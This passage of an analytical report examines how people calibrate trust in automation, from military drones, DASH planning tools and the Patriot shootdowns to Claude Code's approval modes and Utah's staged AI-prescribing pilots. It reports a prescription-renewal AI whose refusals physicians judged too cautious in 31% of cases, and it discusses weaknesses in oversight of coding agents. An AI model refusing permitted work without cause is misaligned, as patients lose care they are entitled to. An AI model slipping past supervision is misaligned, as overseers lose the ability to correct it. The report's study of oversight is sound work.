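The panel's moderator asked how pilots would learn to adapt as the software changed. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, replied, "We're not there yet." Jensen said that managing other aircraft as well as one's own is still a heavy mental burden, though he expects this to ease as the software improves. Until then, pilots will be checking the drones when they have the least attention to spare, like people in the cockpit experiments who had to steer while watching the gauges.

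Trust also matters to people who never control a drone. Jensen gave the example of a 150-aircraft strike force in which every pilot has to trust the drones to keep to their assigned airspace. Most of those pilots would have no personal experience with the software and would have to rely on the unit's records.

The unit has since run two exercises. In one at Edwards Air Force Base in California, announced in April 2026, ordinary operators rather than test pilots or engineers controlled every flight by Anduril's drone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of the aircraft, said that an "85% solution" in a unit's hands today was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. Early delivery lets operators find faults sooner, but they have to learn which capabilities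 are still missing.

The other exercise was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 20 to 24 July 2026. The unit flew the drones alongside crewed aircraft and practised operating them away from a normal test site. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* describes the flights as a demonstration of reliability but gives no failure rate. Members of the Air Force's independent test centre watched and plan to use such exercises to collect data for fielding decisions.

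In both exercises, the software changed while operators were gaining experience with it. If they trusted it more in July than in April, the cause could have been better software, their own practice or their commanders' enthusiasm. The unit could separate these effects by keeping one group of operators on an old version for a few weeks while another group used each new version. It could also have newcomers fly the latest version, to see how much of any improvement depends on experience.

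### DARPA's dogfighting programme

Pilots' trust was one of the main subjects of an earlier programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created ACE to develop software that could fly a fighter in a dogfight, where pilots are close enough to see each other's aircraft. The software would handle the manoeuvres while the pilot directed the wider battle.

Under the plan described in DARPA's *ACE*, pilots had to be able to trust the software in a dogfight before the programme moved on to longer-range fights. The programme also aimed to measure, calibrate, increase and predict that trust. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it, because a pilot who trusts the software too much needs to trust it less.

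DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that in 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 with a human pilot, the first such test in the air. In May 2024, the software flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall's flight showed that a senior leader was willing to rely on the software for one flight, but not whether a squadron should rely on it.

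*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to measure pilots' trust during a flight without stopping to ask them. In live flights with nine combat scenarios, nine pilots each managed a mission while watching an autonomous agent fly the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how much they cross-checked its actions, and their mental workload, then used questionnaires to validate these measures. Scielzo and Lin describe ACE as similarly judging trust from eye tracking and from how pilots used the interface to the AI.

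Highland and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not yet distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little. A count of disengagements includes both the pilot who rightly switches the agent off just before it flies into a hill and the pilot who wrongly switches it off during a sound manoeuvre. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the agent would have done next, which they could find out in a simulator by letting it carry on.

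The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a pilot in DARPA tests several years ago who was convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him and turned it off before it could help with the flight. The article doesn't give enough detail to tell whether he was wrong.

A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, did have a comparison condition. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), pilots carried out combat tasks during live manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. They did so with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. With the system, they performed better overall, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

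This study separates trust from ability better than most military trials do. The attention system helped the pilot without improving the agent's flying, so trust rose for some other reason. The extra trust was better calibrated if pilots had been watching a dependable agent too closely, but it could lead them to miss a failure if they had already been watching it about as much as it needed. Either way, the better performance counts in the system's favour as long as pilots still notice when the agent goes wrong.

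Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA's successor to ACE, now deals with longer-range fights between several aircraft. Its test aircraft are standard F-16s with an added kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with one switch, which is the simplest form of adaptable automation. In DARPA (2026), the programme's outgoing manager said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. The incoming manager is Patrick Highland, who led the 2022 study of pilots' trust.

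### Robotic vehicles under live fire

The U.S. Army has tried a similar arrangement on the ground, in which soldiers in one vehicle remotely control armed robotic vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied a platoon that did this at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight soldiers trained to drive the robotic vehicles and fire their weapons, and four trained to operate the crewed vehicles the eight rode in. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

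Evaluators scored each robotic vehicle's crew in seven engagements, mainly on how quickly the crew dealt with the targets. A score of 70 to 100 counted as qualifying.

| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Total, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |

The paper gives crew 3's total as 684, but the crew's seven scores add up to 689, which also fits the paper's average for all four crews. Crew 7, which had the least experience, was slow to identify targets and then slow to destroy them.

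Three of the four crews shot well, but they did not trust their vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it 3.50. Both were especially reluctant to use its autonomous functions, which they rated 1.43 and 2.00. Even after substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand. This was partly justified, because the vehicle had technical faults and a low speed limit in autonomous mode.

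The high scores therefore reflect the soldiers' skill at remote control more than the benefits of autonomy. An officer who saw only the scores might conclude that the team was ready to give the machine more tasks, even though the crews had succeeded partly by limiting what it did on its own.

Teamwork was weakest between the vehicles. The soldiers who operated the crewed vehicles had little involvement in the robots' movement or weapons during the firing, and they rated the exercise and its technology poorly. Brewer and colleagues suggest giving them a larger role, such as guarding the robotic vehicle's crew or taking over targets. Display faults also made it harder for soldiers to follow what was happening around them.

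Gunners considered the vehicle's self-driving a problem even though they never used it. The researchers think the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators beside them. If so, one soldier's bad experience or enthusiasm could change a whole crew's trust without the others learning anything about the machine.

The researchers also analysed what crew members said to each other during four of the runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up 6 to 8% of their speech, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Four runs are too few to tell whether better crews talk more about what they see or whether crews have more to talk about when they find targets quickly.

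This trial does not show growth in the machine's abilities or the soldiers' trust, because the researchers report only one set of results, from an early version of the equipment. They expect trust to rise with better reliability and more practice. To find out what the autonomy contributed, the Army would need to have the same crews repeat the course with the autonomous functions on and off, in varied order. Comparing these crews with a group using ordinary crewed vehicles would show whether the robots helped.

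The soldiers' behaviour also shows a problem for any programme that waits for trust. People who avoid a function because they distrust it build up no record that could change their minds. The crawl stage for the brigade's planning tool avoids this problem because the tool writes drafts that nobody acts on. A robotic vehicle could similarly propose a route while a soldier drives, so that the crew could compare it with the route the soldier takes.

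### Decision speed in the DASH experiments

The Air Force's best-known figures on decision speed come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, companies and military programmers write software for one part of battle management, and officers try it in simulated combat. The table compares the first three events, using figures from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), Breaking Defense and the U.S. Air Force.

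| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and allowed against a target | Choose the best weapon for a target | Write full courses of action |
| What the speed figure covers | The team's decisions | The tool's output | The tool's output |
| Without the tool | Not published in minutes | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
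| With the tool | Seven times faster | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Under a minute |
| Errors | Software about equal to people | Software about equal to people | 97% of the best tool's plans sound, against 48% of people's |

Only the DASH 1 figure measures how long people and software took to reach decisions together. DASH 2 also compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, and Air Force researchers collected data on the crews' workload and teamwork, but the published figures are mostly about the software.

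In DASH 1, battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Comparing each crew with itself prevents differences in talent between crews from skewing the result. However, every crew had already practised on one scenario before using the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. Having half of the crews start with the software would have made it possible to estimate the effect of practice.

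Some of the errors in DASH 2 were small omissions, like the sensor unsuited to the weather. In one case, according to the U.S. Department of War, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

DASH 3 did not test whether developers had fixed the problem with weather, because its simulation could not fully include weather. Instead, people announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97% figure may therefore leave out one kind of error that made the earlier plans fail.

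The experiment's conditions are further reasons to be careful with the comparison between 97% and 48%. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training. The participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

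The software had not seen these problems either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The speed figure does not appear to include the time this took. In a war, the list of available missiles may change every hour, so someone would have to keep repeating this preparation.

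The 97% is also the best score among several tools, and the best score in a group usually includes some luck. Suppose six tools each write 30 plans, and each plan has a 90% chance of being sound. There is about a 70% chance that at least one tool gets 29 or more right, a score of at least 97%. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between the best tool and the people, but that tool could easily do somewhat worse next time.

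The result still matters, because staff in war often face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that retains every page of a briefing would help them. But the result does not show that the tools outperform experienced planners at their normal work. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

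### Why trust rose during DASH

According to the U.S. Air Force, many operators were sceptical at the start of DASH 3, but their trust rose steadily as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", which made her trust the system more. She seems to have treated the plans as drafts to finish, as a staff should at the walk stage.

The Air Force has not published trust ratings from the event or counts of how many bad plans operators caught at the beginning and the end. The operators may have been right to trust the software more. Their trust may also have grown because the software was easy to use and saved them time. Planting a few errors in the first and last sessions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

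A follow-up event in May 2026, called MASH, joined three kinds of tool into one process. The first worked out what could be done about a target, the second chose the means, and the third wrote the courses of action. Operators reported problems to developers sitting directly behind them, who changed the software on the spot. Teams submitted more and better courses of action in the second week, according to Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Because the software changed during the event, it is difficult to separate people's progress from the machine's.

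One captain said a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could now do five or six in that time. During that week, the developers had improved the software and the team had practised. A second team practising for the same week without the software would have allowed the organisers to subtract the effect of practice. A third team using the first week's version would have shown how much the developers' changes contributed.

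Errors can also build up when tools are joined. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects errors between steps, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. With 13 such steps, that falls to about 67%. Real chains may do better, because a later tool can reject an impossible input, or worse, because a later tool may be weaker than the best one in DASH 3. A commander's confidence in each tool would therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of the whole chain.

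In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis of MASH was still under way and early trends pointed to much faster decisions. The next DASH, in July 2026, again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and software measured the teams' work in real time. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the fight, but gives no error rates. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will make it harder to judge what share of the plans were sound.

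### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Unlike the DASH accounts, in which people learned to like software that worked, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame in which a team relied on an AI plan that did not work. The game took place at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025, as part of a course for officers who serve on the staffs of large Army headquarters. The scenario concerned the Army's forces in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

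The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what had happened in earlier games. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. Its plan looked sound, but about 30 minutes into the game the players realised that it ignored limits on available resources. One of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

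They attribute this to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The player's remark fits the definition of automation bias unusually well, because the player deferred to the machine after the team had found evidence against it. The players found the flaw but hesitated to act on it. Counting only how many planted errors a staff notice in a programme would not show this hesitation, so instructors should also record whether the staff change the plan.

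The College held another exercise on 1 July, in which Army strategists in training developed an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students did not simply follow the AI, Donovan, which recommended a much more aggressive policy than the one they chose. But an instructor noticed that none of them had considered how the crisis might affect Taiwan, and that the AI had not mentioned it either.

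The exercise shows that a staff and its AI tool can miss the same point, in which case comparing their two plans would not reveal the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. This goes far beyond the evidence, because the students missed the same point as the AI, and one exercise with GPT-4o, which is far less capable than newer models, cannot establish the limits of all such systems.

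Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential". Neither game showed any sign that trust grew with experience. On 18 July, the players turned to the machine at the first opportunity, before its work in the game had given them a reason to rely on it. Wilcox and Metcalf report no change in the machine's abilities during play. The game is therefore a warning about unearned trust, but it does not show whether earning that trust in stages would have prevented the mistake.

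They recommend that planners think about a problem before asking an AI, and that instructors make the models fail in training so that officers see the models' limits. Both ideas resemble the crawl stage. But the team on 18 July had begun without AI and still deferred to it, which suggests that a short delay is not enough. The players might have resisted better if they had first had to finish their own plan.

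Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the team's hesitation was due to the machine. People also stick with bad plans written by colleagues, particularly when time is short. The College could test this by giving the same flawed plan to a few dozen teams, telling half that it came from an AI and half from an experienced planner, and timing how long each team took to abandon it.

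## Evidence from systems in regular use

Experiments and military trials rarely last more than a few weeks, so they show little about what people do once a machine has become routine. Systems in regular use fill some of that gap. American crews have worked with automatic air defences for decades, and programmers have let an AI agent write and run code in millions of interactions. Utah's pilot programmes for AI prescribing have produced only early results, but they include written rules for when the software may do more.

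### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode it picks out the threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode it fires by itself unless a person stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from Iraq and killed both crew members. The British inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because a power fault had disabled its reply equipment without any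 warning to the men on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered threats in general, but not Iraq's particular weapons or how to recognise a false alarm.

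Doctrine and training were only one of eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

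On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as UPI reported in *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004).

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, traces these accidents partly to how the Army ran the Patriot system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. The study cites a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that found the Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software badly suited to the mission. Critics also faulted the training for drilling routines instead of judgement.

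Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Human approval did little to protect the Tornado, because the crew judged the computer's classification mostly on information from the same computer. A link to headquarters would have given them a second source. Designers who keep a human in the loop should therefore check what that person can find out independently of the machine.

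Kahn and colleagues think the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also made operators trust it too readily. That success is disputed, since UPI described the system in 2004 as having failed to work properly since 1991. Even a perfect record against ballistic missiles would have been weak evidence that the Patriot could tell a friendly jet from an enemy weapon. Lee and See describe this problem as one of functional specificity, and in the Patriot's case it had fatal results.

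### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has much the same range of modes as the Patriot, up to firing without human input, but the Navy has kept people more involved. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement by default | People identify contacts and make the decision |
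| Attitude that training encouraged | Trust the system and fire early | Expect equipment to fail and look for other evidence |
| Accident | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 |
| Error by the crew | Accepted a wrong identification | Did not act on a correct identification |

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

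Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can push its people to trust a machine or to doubt it, and that accidents can happen either way. That seems right, but the contrast between the two services is less clear than the table suggests. The study's main evidence of Navy scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident. The Navy may have become more sceptical because of the accident, so the manual doesn't show how the ship's crew had trained.

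Scepticism about equipment is also different from reluctance to fire. Under the 1991 manual, crews who got no correct reply to the identification signal were to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, but if time was short, the rule was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew with one minute to decide could have shot down the Tornado by following that rule.

### What a handful of accidents can show

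These accidents show that trained crews can approve a wrong target or misread a correct identification. The British inquiry is especially useful because it reconstructs what the crew saw and how long they had to decide.

The accidents cannot show how often either error happens. Estimating that would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often crews rejected a wrong classification. When a crew saves an aircraft by holding fire, there may never be an inquiry because no aircraft was lost.

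The three accidents also cannot show which service had the safer approach. One system must have at least two of them, even if both systems are equally safe. The accidents also happened in different wars, 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats.

It is just as hard to say how much of the blame belongs to misplaced trust. The inquiry concluded that a working encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown, and fixing one of the other problems might have prevented it too. The Cove, an Australian Army website, also describes several compounding failures rather than a single cause. Training crews to trust the Patriot removed one chance to stop the mistake.

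The most direct lesson for a brigade is to include false alarms in training. The loss of the Tornado also supports the brigade's rule that a lost link lowers the machine's autonomy, although that rule can be risky in air defence. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for more evidence could have died. Because crews have so little time, much of the problem has to be fixed before the engagement, for example by narrowing what the computer may classify as a threat.

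### Experienced users of a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, it asks for approval before each of these actions. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, using data on people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

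| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

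Programming is well suited to this kind of supervision because people can test code and compare versions before they release it. In a wider sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

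The same figures also fit a less favorable explanation, that many users stop checking. Anthropic reports automatic approval and interruptions as separate trends across all users, so most of the extra interruptions could come from careful users who still approve each step, while those who switched to automatic approval have stopped checking.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of how much users check an agent's work. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

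More interruptions may not make up for the checks that users give up. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for the agent's permission requests, so people refuse about 7%. If a turn contained five requests (an invented figure), each with an independent 7% chance of refusal, about 30% of turns would include at least one refusal. A user who switches to automatic approval loses all of those chances to correct the agent, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace only a few of them. Refusals and interruptions therefore need to be counted together.

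A 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. If he is right, some users who switch to automatic approval are giving up checks that had already become a formality.

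### Why the coding figures are hard to interpret

Both explanations assume that people change their habits as they gain experience, but the trend could have other causes. The agent asks for approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some new users may want automatic approval from the start but take a while to find the setting.

People who dislike the agent may also stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people try it, and 200 always use automatic approval while 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 quit and everyone else stays, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody changed how they use approval. The most experienced users in the data are certainly unusual, because a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 between late September and the study's publication in mid-February.

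As Anthropic notes, harder tasks could explain the rise in interruptions because they need more human input. But people do not always supervise difficult work more closely. In the sample from customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, but that does not show that less checking is enough.

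The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to different kinds of work.

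Research on other professions is mixed on whether experience makes people more careful. Wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists most in the mammogram experiment, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more agent-written code. They might have become less careful or learned to give the agent clearer instructions.

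Later changes to the product will make the trend harder to follow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a second piece of software checks each action for danger before it runs. Someone who chooses this setting has handed part of the checking to another machine rather than dropping it. Willison notes that this second check would still have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases.

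Researchers could separate skill from laxity by following the same people from their first session and recording how many of the agent's errors reach the finished code. A company could also plant errors in the work of volunteers with different amounts of experience. If experienced users caught as many errors with automatic approval as they had when approving each step, the case for skill would be much stronger.

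Anthropic already concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. Such a rule could indeed add many approval clicks without improving safety much. But the company sells the agent, and its data do not show how many errors users miss, whether they approve every action or supervise more loosely. The case for looser supervision is also much weaker when people cannot test or undo the result, as with most military uses of force.

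### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The software examines photographs of the face and answers to set questions, then chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, the software gains autonomy in three stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the second stage as 500 patients, so the third would begin after the 600th, and adds that physicians review second-stage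 prescriptions daily.

The state's own account is stricter in some ways and looser in others. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance to the next stage, the software must match the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that rules out treatment. Reviews then take place weekly, after the fact, and the last stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10%. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement* with the company (2026) requires it to follow an attached safety protocol, and all parties must sign any change.

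Physicians check more patients in Utah's earlier pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. They check the first 250 in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The table applies the 3/*n* rule for clean records to both pilots.

| Point at which checking is relaxed | Patients so far | Failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out |
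|---|---|---|
| Acne software starts to prescribe alone | 100 | Up to 3% |
| Physicians start to check only a sample | 500 | Up to 0.6% |
| Renewal software starts to act alone | 250 | Up to 1.2% |
| Physicians start to check only a sample | 1,250 | Up to 0.24% |

A failure rate of 3% may be tolerable in prescribing a skin cream if a physician reviews each prescription soon afterwards and most mistakes do little lasting harm. It would be far too high for software that chooses targets. The threshold of 100 therefore makes sense only with the short list of treatments and the later review.

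If one physician catches only 80% of bad prescriptions, a clean record over 100 patients is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.75%. Two physicians who each catch 80% and judge independently would together catch 96%, which would lower that upper bound to about 3.1%.

### What the count leaves out

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases, so it would be normal for physicians to disagree with a few prescriptions in 100 patients. If they agreed with exactly 95% over 100 patients, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. With the same result over 500 patients, it could be as high as about 7%. Many disagreements may be between two reasonable treatments, so the separate rule on hard stops matters more for safety.

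For that rule, only patients who should trigger a hard stop count as tests. If one applicant in 20 should, 100 applicants provide only five tests, and software that missed 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of passing all five. With 500 applicants, the software would face 25 tests, and a clean record could not rule out a miss rate of about 11%. Regulators could get better evidence quickly by giving the software a few hundred invented patients who all have a reason for refusal. The Utah Office of AI Policy has outside auditors stress-test the software's guardrails, but it describes no similar test of whether the reviewing physicians catch bad prescriptions.

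In early results from the renewal pilot, whether the software would meet a 95% agreement threshold depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. When they did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

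The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has started an independent review. Physicians also thought 31% of the software's refusals were too cautious, and one of the company's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. After such a change, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the version in use.

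Utah's renewal software covers about 190 drugs, and at first it could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Utah has since corrected this weakness by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Keeping the brigade tool's record on road timings separate from its record on bridges applies the same idea.

Sampling in the last stage will find common faults much sooner than rare ones. Suppose the acne software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and six are bad, a rate of 0.6%, which a clean record over 500 patients cannot rule out. A random 10% sample has about a 47% chance of including at least one bad prescription in a given month, and about an 85% chance over three months. By then the software would have issued 18 bad prescriptions. Complaints and reports of side effects might reveal the fault earlier.

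The medical profession has objected to the principle of relaxing review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the renewal pilot to be suspended. The state's Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason addresses the concern about the pilot's first stage but not its later ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in such schemes.

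The state replied to the board that the software must prove consistently safe in each stage before the next begins. After seven months, the renewal pilot was still in its first stage, possibly because regulators were strict or too few patients used the service.

### Who changes the level

In air defence, the Army used doctrine to set the Patriot's usual level of autonomy before the war in Iraq began. Crews trusted the system because they had been trained to, not because they had seen it distinguish friendly jets from missiles in that war. Doctrine gives an army time to think through a decision that a crew must make in a minute, but it may rest on assumptions that do not fit the war the crew is fighting.

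Users of Claude Code set its level of autonomy themselves. They know the task and can change the level immediately, but nobody tests whether they still catch errors. Claude Code can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

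In Utah, the software must complete a set number of cases with a good enough record before its level of autonomy can rise, however confident the physician or the company is. In the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy must also approve the move to the second stage. Of the three, this is the closest to a programme that raises autonomy in stages based on measured reliability. The process is slow, so it is better suited to treating acne than to a battle in which the enemy changes tactics every week.

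Lowering the level of autonomy is much quicker than raising it. A company in Utah must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. A programmer can stop a coding agent in seconds. An officer supervising a planning tool in combat needs to be able to act as fast as the programmer, without first asking a headquarters that may be out of contact.
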